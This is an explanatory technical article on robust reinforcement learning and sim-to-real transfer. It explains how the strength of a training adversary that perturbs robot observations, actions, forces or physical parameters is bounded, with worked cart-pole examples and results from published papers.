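# Limiting the adversary in robust reinforcement learning and sim-to-real transfer

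## Why an adversary in training needs a limit

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make a series of decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Robust reinforcement learning adds an adversary to the training. While the program practises a task, usually in a simulator, the adversary pushes the simulated robot, corrupts its sensor readings or alters its physics, so that the program learns to cope with conditions it would not otherwise have met. Much of the work concerns robots whose controllers learn in simulation and then have to run on real hardware.

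The result of training depends heavily on what the adversary is allowed to do. If it can only nudge a robot, the robot stays unprepared for a shove, but if it can do anything, it can make every attempt fail and leave the robot little to learn from. Setting the limit involves two easily confused questions, whether a disturbance could happen and whether any controller could cope with it.

### Policies, returns and the reality gap

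The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process. A state describes the situation at one moment, and an action is what the program does in that state. For each state and action, the model gives a reward and the probability of every possible next state (the transition probabilities). It also gives the probability of starting in each state. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. For a cart that balances a hinged pole, the state is the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and turning speed, and the action is the force of the motor.

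A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, from what the program has observed. Its return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards discounted. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes on the theory, writes the expected return as

R = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return in one fixed environment.

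That environment is usually a simulator, because real robots are slow, costly and breakable. No simulator is exact, and *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists dozens of discrepancies. Simulators rarely model batteries, although a drop in voltage under load cuts the torque a motor can deliver. Many add sensor noise of a fixed size, while real noise changes with temperature, motion and lighting and is correlated over time. A policy can score well by exploiting the simulator's errors. The reality gap is the difference between simulator and physical system that makes a trained policy perform worse after transfer. Aljalbout and colleagues measure the loss in performance separately, as the absolute difference between a policy's expected return in simulation and in reality. They point out that this loss can be small even when the simulator is wrong, provided the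 policy tolerates the errors.

One popular way to get such tolerance is domain randomisation, which trains a policy without an adversary on simulator parameters drawn at random from a chosen distribution. It has contributed to dexterous robot hands, four-legged walking and champion-level drone racing. But its objective is normally the average return over the draws, so a policy can score well and still fail badly in a rare condition. Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, consider this unacceptable in many applications where safety or regulation demands good performance even in rare conditions. Robust training instead optimises the return in the worst case.

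### Training as a game

The policy in training is the protagonist. The adversary chooses perturbations, meaning any changes to observations, actions, forces, physical parameters or starting conditions, and it chooses them to lower the protagonist's return. Write π for the protagonist's policy, θ for a perturbation and A for the set of perturbations the adversary may use. Robust training then aims at

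max over π of ( min over θ in A of R(π, θ) )

The inner minimum is a policy's expected return under the perturbation that hurts it most. The outer maximum selects the policy with the highest worst-case return. The game is zero-sum because the adversary gains whatever the policy loses.

In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. The protagonist's policy is a best reply to the adversary, and the adversary's perturbations are the most damaging ones available against that policy. Either side may have to randomise. At an equilibrium, taking the max and the min in either order gives the same value. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) builds its method on this equality. When both sides are neural networks, training can usually only approximate an equilibrium.

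The set A limits when the adversary may act as well as the size of its perturbations. In the basic robust decision process, the adversary fixes the transition probabilities once, before the episode starts, while in the game of Pinto and colleagues both players see the state and act at every time step. An example from Grand-Clément shows how much this timing can matter. From a starting state, one of two actions leads to a state worth 1 point and the other to a state worth nothing, after which the process returns to the start. The adversary decides beforehand which action is the good one. A policy without memory can do no better than choose at random each time, but one with memory can choose at random once, see where it ended up, and pick the right action from then on. At a discount factor of 0.9, their worst-case returns are about 2.4 and 4.3, respectively. If the adversary could choose again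 on every visit, memory would not help.

Perturbations can enter training in several places. The adversary can falsify observations, such as the measured angle of the pole. It can distort actions on their way to the motor, or push on the robot's body. It can change physical parameters such as mass and friction, or choose the starting conditions, so that the pole begins with a tilt. These places match fairly well the mismatches that Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, identify between simulators and reality: incomplete or noisy observations, delays between a command and its effect, and different odds for the next state. (They add a fourth, rewards that a designer worked out in the simulator and that fit reality badly.)

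One kind of perturbation can sometimes stand in for another. Pinto and colleagues, for example, treat high friction as an extra force at the points of contact, against the direction of motion. But pushing a robot's foot is unlikely to teach it to handle a delayed camera image.

### Admissible, realistic and feasible perturbations

The admissible set is the set A above, the perturbations the adversary is allowed to use. Theorists of robust decision processes call it the uncertainty set. The realistic set contains the perturbations that could occur in deployment. The feasible set contains those under which some policy could still reach a stated level of return or safety. Lanier and colleagues write λ for the stated level and define the feasible set as

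F = { θ : max over π of R(π, θ) ≥ λ }

In an invented example, a cart balances a pole in a workshop where side forces reach 8 newtons (N). With the cart's motor, the best possible policy can keep the pole up against forces of up to 12 N. The simulator can apply up to 50 N. The realistic set runs from 0 to 8 N, the feasible set from 0 to 12 N, and the admissible set from 0 to whatever cap the designer chooses.

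None of the realistic, feasible and admissible sets has to contain another. A push of 10 N is feasible but not realistic. A push of 7 N is both, but it is not admissible if the cap is 5 N. If the cap is 50 N, a push of 40 N is admissible but neither realistic nor feasible. Every realistic push in this workshop is feasible, but if the cart moved to a corridor where trolleys bumped it with 15 N, it would face a realistic push that no policy could survive. More training would not help, though a stronger motor might.

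The two figures also come from different kinds of evidence, and neither can be worked out from the other. Someone can find the 8 N by measuring pushes in the workshop, and the 12 N by testing policies on the cart or in a good simulator.

A perturbation is feasible if some policy can handle it, even a policy that specialises in that perturbation. Two perturbations can therefore both be feasible although no single policy handles both. An example is a push from the left and a push from the right that the sensors register too late to tell apart.

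### The cart under four caps

Suppose that an episode lasts 200 time steps and the protagonist receives 1 point for each step with the pole up. Each episode includes one push. The protagonist chooses only how strong a push to brace for, and bracing for F newtons takes motor effort that reduces the reward by F/40 points per step. If the push is no stronger than F, the pole stays up and the return is 200 − 5F. If the push is stronger, the pole falls after 20 steps and the return is 20 − F/2. The motor limits F to 12 N. Under each cap, the protagonist chooses the F with the highest worst-case return.

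| Cap on the adversary | Protagonist braces for | Worst-case return in training | Return in use, 4 N push | Return in use, 8 N push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 N | 5 N | 175 | 175 | 17.5 |
| 8 N | 8 N | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| 12 N | 12 N | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| 50 N | nothing | 20 | 20 | 20 |

When the adversary's force is capped at 5 N, the protagonist handles ordinary pushes very well but falls at 8 N. The designer would not see this weakness in the training record, because once trained, the protagonist never fell in the simulator.

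The 8 N cap equals the strongest push that occurs in the workshop, and no policy has a better worst case over the pushes there than the one trained under this cap. The designer has to know how strong those pushes can get to set the cap.

Trained at 12 N, the protagonist still never falls, but it loses 20 points in every episode by guarding against pushes that do not occur. Researchers in robust training often complain about this excess caution. The caution is useful if the workshop measurements were off and pushes of 10 N occur, because this protagonist stays upright under pushes that topple the one trained at 8 N.

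With a cap of 50 N, training collapses, and the protagonist learns the same policy it would have learned with no adversary. The adversary pushes with more than 12 N, and the pole falls whatever the protagonist does. Bracing then only adds to the penalty, so the best reply is not to brace. Raising the cap from 12 N to 13 N would have had the same effect, because a single push that the protagonist cannot withstand is enough. A real protagonist would react to pushes instead of bracing in advance, so the change would probably be less clear-cut, but the error would be in the same direction.

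A limit that is too narrow leaves out disturbances that will occur, and one that is too broad includes disturbances that won't. The damage from a limit that is too broad depends on whether the extra disturbances are feasible. In the example, the policy loses some return with a cap between 8 and 12 N, and loses the whole skill with a cap above 12 N.

### How far a worst-case guarantee reaches

Once the game has a solution, the protagonist's expected return cannot drop below the worst-case value under any admissible perturbation. Grand-Clément gives a probabilistic version of this guarantee for a designer who builds the admissible set from random observations of the true system. The probability that the policy achieves at least its computed worst-case return on the true system is no smaller than the probability that the set contains that system. This holds because the worst case is a minimum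 over every system in the set, including the true one if it is there. The policy may also do well on systems outside the set, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

This is a reason to make the set large. But enlarging a set can never raise the worst-case value, because the minimum is then taken over more cases. This is why the figures for training in the table fall from 175 to 160, 140 and 20. A designer who wants the guarantee to cover more conditions has to accept a guaranteed value that is lower or, at best, the same.

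Training collapses when the adversary has no limit because the adversary's reward is the negative of the protagonist's return. Its best choice is therefore a task on which every policy scores badly. If such a task is allowed, the inner minimum falls on it for every policy. The objective then no longer depends on how a policy performs on solvable tasks, so two policies that differ only there count as equally good. The protagonist also gets little training data from solvable tasks, because the adversary rarely chooses them.

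Lanier and colleagues observed this in a small grid task. The protagonist searches for a hidden goal on a platform surrounded by lava, and the adversary can put the goal in the lava. Under the plain worst-case objective, the adversary learned to always put it there. The protagonist then learned to jump into the lava immediately, because searching the platform only wasted time.

Domain randomisation is less exposed to this problem, but not immune. If a designer drew the pushes on the invented cart evenly from 0 to 50 N, 24% of them would be within the motor's ability, and bracing for 12 N would still give the best average. An adversary would never choose the pushes in that 24%. In the lava task, most of the candidate goals were impossible, and random draws led to the same useless jump.

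### From robust control to adversarial training

Planning against a hostile disturbance is older than deep learning. H-infinity control, a branch of control engineering, treats the disturbance as an opponent in a zero-sum game and seeks a controller that keeps errors small relative to the size of the disturbance. In 2000, Morimoto and Doya brought this game into reinforcement learning, with a "disturber" that learns alongside the controller. Grand-Clément dates robust Markov decision processes to 1973 and the field's active period to the mid-2000s. In 2005, Nilim and El Ghaoui used a minimax form of dynamic programming to solve problems with finitely many states and a fixed number of steps.

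For most nonlinear systems, nobody can find the optimal strategies of such a game analytically. In 2017 Pinto and colleagues, who trace their work to Morimoto and Doya, used neural networks instead. They trained the protagonist against a fixed adversary, then the adversary against a fixed protagonist, and repeated the cycle. The adversary applied forces at chosen points on a simulated robot. In their tests, the resulting policies mostly coped better with changes in mass and friction than ordinarily trained ones.

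In this method, the designer adjusts how much force the adversary can apply. With no force, training is ordinary reinforcement learning. As the force grows, the protagonist trains on an ever worse fraction of outcomes. Very large forces make learning unstable, and Pinto and colleagues note that an "unreasonably strong adversary" can always keep the protagonist from completing its task. Lanier and colleagues grant that a designer can tune the range of a single force on a cart by hand, making it as wide as possible without spoiling the training. They doubt that this is practical when the adversary controls many coefficients, the layout of a building or the timing of events.

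## Limits set by hand on the size of a perturbation

The designer of the invented cart chose the caps by hand before training, as happens in much of robust training. The designer decides what the adversary may disturb, how to measure the size of a disturbance, and how large it may get. That maximum size is the radius of the admissible set, usually written ε. The same ε can allow mild or crippling disturbances, depending on what the adversary disturbs and the units used to measure it.

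### False observations

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduces the state-adversarial Markov decision process with the example of a car that plans its route by GPS and may drive into a wall if the reading is slightly off. When the true state is s, the adversary picks a state ν(s) from a set B(s) and shows it to the protagonist. The protagonist acts on ν(s), but the environment moves on from s, so the false reading has an effect only through the action. Zhang and colleagues think a changed mass or length is better modeled by the robust decision process, in which the protagonist sees the true state.

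In their experiments, the adversary's choices are

B(s) = { ŝ : |ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i }

This is the ball of radius ε in the ℓ∞ norm, which measures a change by its largest coordinate. It is shaped like a box, and the adversary can shift every coordinate by ε at once. The simulated humanoid's state in these experiments has 376 coordinates, and ε is 0.075, so the corners of the box lie about 1.45 from the true state in straight-line distance (the ℓ2 norm). An ℓ2 limit of 0.075 would therefore be far tighter.

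For a fixed policy π, the value of a state under the worst adversary satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) [ R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′) ]

and applying this equation repeatedly, from any starting guess, converges to the right values. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) goes on to train the adversary and the protagonist in turn.

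Finding the best policy is harder when an adversary can falsify the policy's readings of the state. An ordinary decision process always has a deterministic policy that is at least as good as any other in every state. Zhang and colleagues built a three-state example in which the ordinary optimal policy earns nothing, because the adversary makes it mistake one state for another and every action it takes is wrong. A policy that acts at random earns something, because false readings do not affect its choices. In some problems of this kind, no memoryless policy is best in every state, and doing better in one state means doing worse in another.

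They also prove a limit on the damage:

V(s) without the adversary − V(s) with it ≤ C × D, where C = 2 [ 1 + γ/(1−γ)² ] × the largest reward

D is the most that a false reading can change the policy's action probabilities, measured by total variation distance (the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions). The bound is loose. At a discount factor of 0.99, C is about 19,800 times the largest reward, while no policy can lose more than 200 times that reward, so the bound rules anything out only if D is below about 1%. Its main use was to motivate a training penalty on how much the policy's actions change within the box.

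The penalty worked well in tests. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, a policy trained with the standard learning algorithm PPO earned a reward of 3,168 undisturbed and 733 under the strongest of five attacks with ε = 0.075. Training on attacked observations in half of the steps lowered these rewards to 174 and 42, while one version of the penalty raised them to 3,704 and 1,224. In the Atari game Pong, changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range took an ordinary player from the maximum score of 21 to the minimum of −21, but a player trained with the penalty still scored 21 under changes of that size.

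### One radius, several units

Suppose a walking robot reports its knee angle in radians and its knee velocity in radians per second. While it walks, the angle has a standard deviation of 0.2 rad and the velocity has one of 4 rad/s. The designer sets the adversary's ε to 0.1.

| | Knee angle | Knee velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Usual variation (one standard deviation) | 0.2 rad | 4 rad/s |
| What ε = 0.1 allows on raw readings | 0.1 rad, 50% of the variation | 0.1 rad/s, 2.5% of the variation |
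| What ε = 0.1 allows on scaled readings | 0.02 rad, 10% of the variation | 0.4 rad/s, 10% of the variation |
| Largest real sensor error | 0.001 rad, 0.5% of the variation | 0.2 rad/s, 5% of the variation |

With a limit of 0.1 on raw readings, the adversary can falsify an angle measured in radians by nearly 6 degrees but can barely change the velocity reading. If the software reported the angle in degrees, the same limit would allow an error of only a tenth of a degree. Dividing each reading by its standard deviation removes this dependence on units, and Zhang and colleagues apply their norm to normalised states on the simulated robots.

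The limit is still unrealistic after scaling, though. The robot in the example measures its angle to within 0.001 rad and calculates its velocity from two angle readings taken 0.01 seconds apart, so the velocity can be wrong by up to 0.002/0.01 = 0.2 rad/s. A scaled ε of 0.05 just covers this error, but it also lets the adversary change the angle by 0.01 rad, ten times the sensor's real error. The designer could give each reading its own radius, but would then have to justify more numbers.

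### Replaced and mixed actions

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, limit an adversary that interferes with actions by a single number α between 0 and 1. They propose two models. In the replacement model, the adversary's action replaces the protagonist's with probability α at each step. In the mixing model, the motor always receives a blend of the protagonist's action a and the adversary's action b:

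executed action = (1 − α) a + α b

Suppose a motor accepts commands from −1 to 1, the protagonist commands 0.6, and α is 0.1. Under replacement, the motor receives 0.6 on nine steps out of ten, on average, and may receive −1 on the tenth. Under mixing, it receives a command between 0.44 and 0.64 on every step. Thus α limits how often the adversary acts under replacement and how much it can change the command under mixing. Tessler and colleagues compare replacement to a sudden shove, and mixing to a steady force such as the extra weight of a heavier robot.

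Under replacement, some deterministic policy is always optimal, but under mixing the protagonist may have to randomise. The replacement problem is also a special case of the robust decision process, with an admissible set that is rectangular (the adversary chooses separately in each state).

To choose α, Tessler and colleagues trained Hopper policies at five values from 0.01 to 0.2 and tested them without an adversary on body masses not used in training. Replacement worked best between 0.1 and 0.15, and they chose 0.1, the more conservative value. Mixing showed no clear pattern, and small changes in the settings could change the results drastically. They used the Hopper settings on other simulated robots without further tuning. Replacement and mixing both beat ordinary training in most cases, even with no disturbance.

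Replacement did worse than ordinary training on the inverted pendulum, a pole on a cart. Tessler and colleagues offer two possible explanations. They had tuned α on a different robot, and an adversary this strong may keep the protagonist from balancing the pole at all. If so, an α of 0.1 is feasible for one machine but not for another.

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, drop the blend and let the adversary add a perturbation δ to the action, with no coordinate of δ larger than ε. They don't train an adversary as a separate network. They train a second value function, which estimates the return on the assumption that the worst δ will strike at every later step:

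Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[ min over δ of Q(s′, a′ + δ) ]

The method then updates the policy using a weighted mix of this pessimistic estimate and the ordinary one, with a weight between 0.4 and 0.6. In the version built on TD3, another standard learning algorithm, the two estimates sometimes lead to opposite changes to the policy, and the method removes the conflicting part of each change.

On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, TD3 scored 9,745 undisturbed and 2,941 under the strongest attack, while the new method scored 12,088 and 3,228. Nie and colleagues also ran the two models of Tessler and colleagues and reported the better of the two scores in each test. Without disturbance, that score was only 1,461 on HalfCheetah and 705 on the four-legged Ant, where TD3 scored 5,548. These results are hard to reconcile with the gains that Tessler and colleagues had reported. Part of the gap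 may come from tuning, because Nie and colleagues ran the older models as a baseline and the mixing model was already known to be sensitive to its settings.

Nie and colleagues tuned ε for each task between 0.1 and 0.3. On Walker2d, a two-legged walker, they also varied the training radius while keeping the test radius at 0.2. Training radii between 0.20 and 0.25 worked best overall. The smaller radii did better under mild random disturbances, and the larger ones did better under strong attacks. On this task at least, training with a radius slightly above the test radius helped, but going far above it did not.

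### Forces on the body

In 2017, Pinto and colleagues designed an adversary that applied forces to weak points they had picked on each of five simulated robots. The protagonist could not apply such forces itself. They compared this method with TRPO, a standard algorithm of the time, trained without an adversary. They trained 50 policies per task with each method, for 100 rounds on the pendulum and 500 on the other tasks. The table gives the returns of the best policy from each method, measured without disturbances.

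| Robot | Where the adversary pushed | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | Centre of the pole | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah | Torso and both feet | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | Centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | Foot | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker2d | Both feet | 5,418 | 5,854 |

The best policies were therefore close, but on the four harder robots the adversarial method did better on average over all 50. Pinto and colleagues then held each protagonist fixed and trained a new adversary against it. The adversarially trained policies held up better, which is unsurprising because they had trained against similar opponents.

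The tests with changed mass and friction are more informative, because both were fixed during training. The Hopper adversary's behaviour suggests why the training carried over. It pushed against the robot's motion in the air, and pushed upwards when the foot touched the ground. The upward push reduced friction, so the protagonist had in effect practised on slippery ground. All of these tests took place in simulation. The paper also does not give the size of the forces, so a reader cannot compare them with real disturbances such as a gust of wind or a kick.

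### Ranges for physical parameters

A designer can also let the adversary choose each physical parameter from an interval, such as a mass within 20% of its nominal value. The same intervals are harsher with an adversary than under domain randomisation, and the difference grows with the number of parameters. With ten parameters, the chance that independent, uniform draws all fall in the worst tenth of their ranges is one in ten billion. An adversary can choose those values directly, so intervals that suit random draws may be much too wide for an adversary.

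Some errors lie outside every such range. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, show this by rewriting errors in parameters as extra torques at the joints. The idea is easiest to see with a single joint. Suppose the simulator models it as

I q̈ + b q̇ = τ

where q is the joint's angle, q̇ its velocity, q̈ its acceleration, I its inertia, b its damping and τ the motor torque. If the true inertia and damping are I + ΔI and b + Δb, the real joint obeys

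I q̈ + b q̇ = τ − ΔI q̈ − Δb q̇

So the wrong parameters have the same effect as an extra torque on the simulated joint, and the simulator's equations fix the form of that torque. When the joint is at rest, the extra torque is zero for any ΔI and Δb. Real electric motors, however, have cogging, a magnetic pull towards certain positions. Because cogging acts even at rest, widening the ranges for inertia and damping will never produce it.

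Cha and colleagues carry out this rearrangement for a whole robot, including gravity, the motors and contact with the ground. For domain randomisation to transfer, the real error should ideally be one of the torque functions that the simulator's parameters can produce. Simulators often cannot produce it because their motor models are too simple, or because they do not let the user change a parameter such as contact softness during training. The argument also applies to an adversary that chooses from the same parameters.

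Their alternative is a small neural network that reads the state of the simulated robot and outputs an extra torque for each joint. Its weights are drawn afresh at random for every episode. The perturbation is

extra torque = σ × tanh( network(state) )

and because tanh stays between −1 and 1, no joint receives more than σ. The torque can depend on the state in complicated ways, while its size still has a cap set by hand. Since the network's weights are random, it does not try to defeat the protagonist, and the method is a form of domain randomisation over functions. On TOCABI, a humanoid 1.8 metres tall that weighs 100 kilograms, Cha and colleagues report better robustness than existing methods gave, both in simulation and on the real machine.

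A wider class of errors may still not include the real one. For example, simple simulators leave out hysteresis in the gears, which makes the torque depend on how the joint reached its position. The network's input describes only the present state and the last action, so the network can capture little of that history.

### Caution and low returns

In a zero-sum game, an adversary with a capped perturbation usually does the most damage by staying at the cap. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2019) reports this behavior in a simulated car trained to keep or change lanes on an empty three-lane road. The car could accelerate or brake by up to 3 m/s² and steer by up to 20 degrees. The adversary could disturb each control by up to 20% of its maximum, or 0.6 m/s² and 4 degrees.

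The paper describes three failures. The protagonist became too conservative and performed poorly. It could also fail to recover from early mistakes and settle into bad driving. And because the adversary kept applying the largest disturbance allowed, the protagonist overfitted to it and coped badly with others. The protagonist had five times the adversary's authority over each control, so a good driver could probably have handled disturbances at the cap. The greater problem seems to have been that the protagonist rarely practised against any others.

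Ma and colleagues left the cap in place and changed the adversary's reward to

adversary's reward = −(protagonist's reward) + bonus

The bonus is 3 points per step for each of the two disturbances that stays below the maximum. Early in training, weak and strong disturbances do about equal harm to a poor driver, so the adversary uses weak ones and collects the bonus. As the driver improves, only stronger disturbances do enough harm to make up for the lost bonus. Ma and colleagues report more efficient driving and fewer collisions than with ordinary reinforcement learning. To imitate a transfer to reality, they tested the policies on a second vehicle model, closer to their real test car. They also chose the size of the bonus by hand, trying several values and finding that 3 worked best.

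Low returns can have another cause. In *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2026) studied false observations on four simulated robots. They compared ordinary PPO, adversarial training against the strongest adversary they could compute, and their own method, BARPO. Each pair of figures in the table gives the undisturbed return, then the lowest return under six kinds of attack.

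| Robot | ε | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Adversarial training made the policies much harder to disrupt, but it reduced their undisturbed return by between 32% and 72%. Li and colleagues attribute this loss to the search for a policy rather than to too large an ε. Their theory assumes that no admissible perturbation changes the best action in a state. Under that assumption, the policy that is best without an adversary is also best against one, so robustness need not reduce the undisturbed return.

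Learning algorithms improve a policy in small steps and stop where no small step helps. The strongest adversary sharply lowers the score of every fragile policy, including those between a poor robust policy and a good one, so training gets stuck at the poor one. In an example with two states and two actions, this happened for about a third of the starting policies.

BARPO keeps the radius the same but weakens the adversary, which looks for the false reading that most changes the protagonist's action probabilities, whether or not that change does the most harm. BARPO also adds some of the ordinary training objective. That addition alone accounts for much of the improvement in undisturbed returns. When Li and colleagues added it to the strongest-adversary method, the undisturbed return on Ant rose to 5,390, but the worst return under attack was 1,185, compared with 2,825 for BARPO.

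Timid behaviour after training is therefore weak evidence that the radius is too large. The theory is less reliable than the experiments because a box of fixed size may not satisfy the theory's assumption. Where the best action switches from braking to swerving, two states closer together than ε can have different best actions. The protagonist then has to take a worse action in one of them, however good the search is.

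### How designers choose the numbers

Zhang and colleagues describe B(s) as a task-specific set of neighbouring states, and give bounded sensor error as an example. A limit taken from a sensor's data sheet is an estimate of the realistic set. Cha and colleagues describe a similar practice for physical parameters, in which engineers first set the simulator to measured or manufacturer-supplied values, then pick a range around them that balances generality against performance.

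Many published limits are harder to trace to a physical source. The radii that Zhang and colleagues used range from 0.05 for Walker2d to 1.5 for Reacher, a simulated arm, even though both apply to normalised states. This thirtyfold difference probably reflects how much disturbance each task can tolerate more than how accurate its sensors would be. Six years later, Li and colleagues used the same radii for Hopper and Walker2d, which makes the results comparable but no more realistic.

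When designers try several limits and keep the one with the best test scores, as Tessler et al. and Nie et al. did, the chosen limit depends on the tests. If the tests reproduce the conditions of deployment, the search can find a sensible limit. Otherwise it mostly shows how strong an adversary the learning algorithm can tolerate, which has more to do with feasibility than with realism.

Limits set by hand are still useful because they are easy to set, requiring no data from the real system and no model of which disturbances are likely. Tessler and colleagues consider it a major advantage that their method needs only the number α, though they admit that the method cannot cover every kind of worst case. Hand-set limits are also transparent, since anyone can convert a published ε into degrees or newtons and object that the real sensor is worse.

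A simple limit also makes a policy easier to check. Zhang and colleagues used convex relaxation, which calculates outer bounds on a neural network's output for every input in the box. In the Atari games, they could then count the actions that no perturbation within ε could change. Even a robust policy can be hard to certify this way. One of their Pong players kept its full score of 21 under attack, but the technique could not certify any of its actions.

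The alternative is to attack the policy and record how far its return falls, but this can miss a weakness. In tests by Li and colleagues, the ordinary Hopper policy earned a return of 2,923 under random noise with ε = 0.075. It earned 756 under the most damaging of the attacks that Zhang and colleagues devised in 2020, and 79 under an adversary trained specifically against it with the same ε.

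## Charging the adversary for unlikely perturbations

A hard limit imposes a sharp cutoff that physical disturbances seldom have. With a cap of 8 N on the invented cart, the adversary can apply a push of 7.9 N without penalty but cannot apply one of 8.1 N, although a workshop that produces one will probably produce the other. The adversary can also use rare pushes below the cap as freely as common ones. One remedy was the bonus for mild disturbances in the 2019 driving experiment. Several later methods instead penalize the adversary for its perturbations, usually more heavily for those that are less likely or carry more energy.

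### A price on departures from a prior

The designer first writes down a prior p, a probability distribution that describes how often each perturbation should occur. The adversary then chooses its own distribution ν to minimise

Σ ν(θ) Q(θ) + c × D(ν, p)

Here Q(θ) is the protagonist's expected return from now on if perturbation θ occurs. D is a divergence that measures how far ν departs from p, and c is the weight on this penalty. The adversary can use any perturbation with nonzero prior probability, but it incurs a penalty for making harmful ones more frequent than the prior does.

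Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues proposed this adversary for false observations in *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (2024). Here θ is the false reading, and Q(θ) is the value, in the true state, of the action the protagonist takes on seeing it. One of their reasons was that engineers commonly assume Gaussian sensor noise, which no ball of fixed radius can describe because a Gaussian gives every reading some probability.

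A standard choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(ν, p) = Σ ν(θ) ln( ν(θ)/p(θ) )

which is zero when ν equals p. It gives the adversary's problem an exact solution. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so a multiplier μ enters for that condition, and the derivative with respect to each ν(θ) must vanish:

Q(θ) + c [ ln( ν(θ)/p(θ) ) + 1 ] + μ = 0

So ln(ν(θ)/p(θ)) equals −Q(θ)/c plus a constant that is the same for every θ, and

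ν(θ) = p(θ) exp(−Q(θ)/c) / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all perturbations. The adversary starts from the prior and multiplies each probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the harm.

Suppose there are only two perturbations. A harmless one has prior probability 0.9 and Q = 10, and a harmful one has prior probability 0.1 and Q = 0. At c = 5, their weights are 0.9 × e⁻² ≈ 0.122 and 0.1 × e⁰ = 0.1, so the harmful one gets a probability of 0.1/0.222, or about 0.45.

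| Adversary | Probability of the harmful perturbation | Protagonist's expected return | KL divergence from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard set containing both | 1 | 0 | 2.303 |
| Price c = 2 | 0.94 | 0.6 | 1.958 |
| Price c = 5 | 0.45 | 5.5 | 0.408 |
| Price c = 20 | 0.15 | 8.5 | 0.015 |
| None (draws from the prior) | 0.10 | 9 | 0 |

The adversary approaches the hard worst case as the penalty c falls towards zero, and random draws from the prior as c rises. For physical parameters, drawing from the prior is domain randomisation. The penalty also makes the adversary concentrate harmful perturbations in states where they do more damage. In a state where the protagonist loses 1 point from the harmful perturbation instead of 10, the perturbation's probability at c = 5 is only 0.12.

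### Trials with false readings

With continuous sensor readings, nobody can compute Z exactly. Nakanishi and colleagues therefore drew 64 false readings from the prior at each step, estimated Q for each, and picked one with probability proportional to exp(−Q/c). They added this sampling to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns from both stored and new experience. The prior was a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.30 on Hopper and 0.15 on HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant.

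Training used a price of 4, and tests used prices from 2,048, which is close to plain noise, down to 0, where the adversary takes the worst of its 64 draws. Ordinary SAC lost much of its return as the price fell. On all four robots, the new method matched or beat SAC with the 2020 penalty on changes of action at prices of 4 and above. On Hopper, it did worse than that baseline at prices between 0 and 1, where the attacks were stronger than any it had trained against. On HalfCheetah, training at a price of 2,048 instead gave a higher return without disturbances but less robustness to strong attacks.

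The sampling also limits the adversary. A reading with a prior probability of 1 in 10,000 appears among 64 draws on only about 0.6% of steps, so even an adversary that faces no penalty can rarely use it. Nakanishi and colleagues consider this limit realistic for engineering noise. They advise against the method where designers expect cyber attacks, because with inputs as large as images the draws may never include the worst case.

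The same group extended the idea in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025). The paper proves that, for a fixed protagonist, the value function of an adversary charged for unlikely perturbations is the protagonist's with the opposite sign, so one learned value function serves both players. When the two learn in turn, each needs its own training steps in the simulator. On HalfCheetah, the shared-value method took 1 million simulator steps, while an alternating version took 6 million.

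The table gives the undisturbed return, then the lowest return under all the attacks tried, for the median training run of each method.

| Robot | Ordinary SAC | SAC with the 2020 penalty | Charged adversary (KL version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10,985 / −51 | 6,350 / 2,026 | 5,881 / 3,584 |
| Hopper | 3,199 / 2,979 | 3,237 / 2,947 | 3,228 / 2,986 |
| Walker2d | 5,866 / 337 | 5,840 / 5,180 | 5,604 / 4,981 |
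| Ant | 6,583 / −1,953 | 6,790 / 68 | 6,719 / 2,757 |

The charged adversary helped greatly on HalfCheetah and Ant but made little difference on Hopper. On Walker2d, the simpler penalty did slightly better. The charged method also included the penalty on every robot except Walker2d, which confounds the comparison. On Ant, PPO with the penalty had a higher worst return of 3,196, but it needed 10 million steps instead of 3 million.

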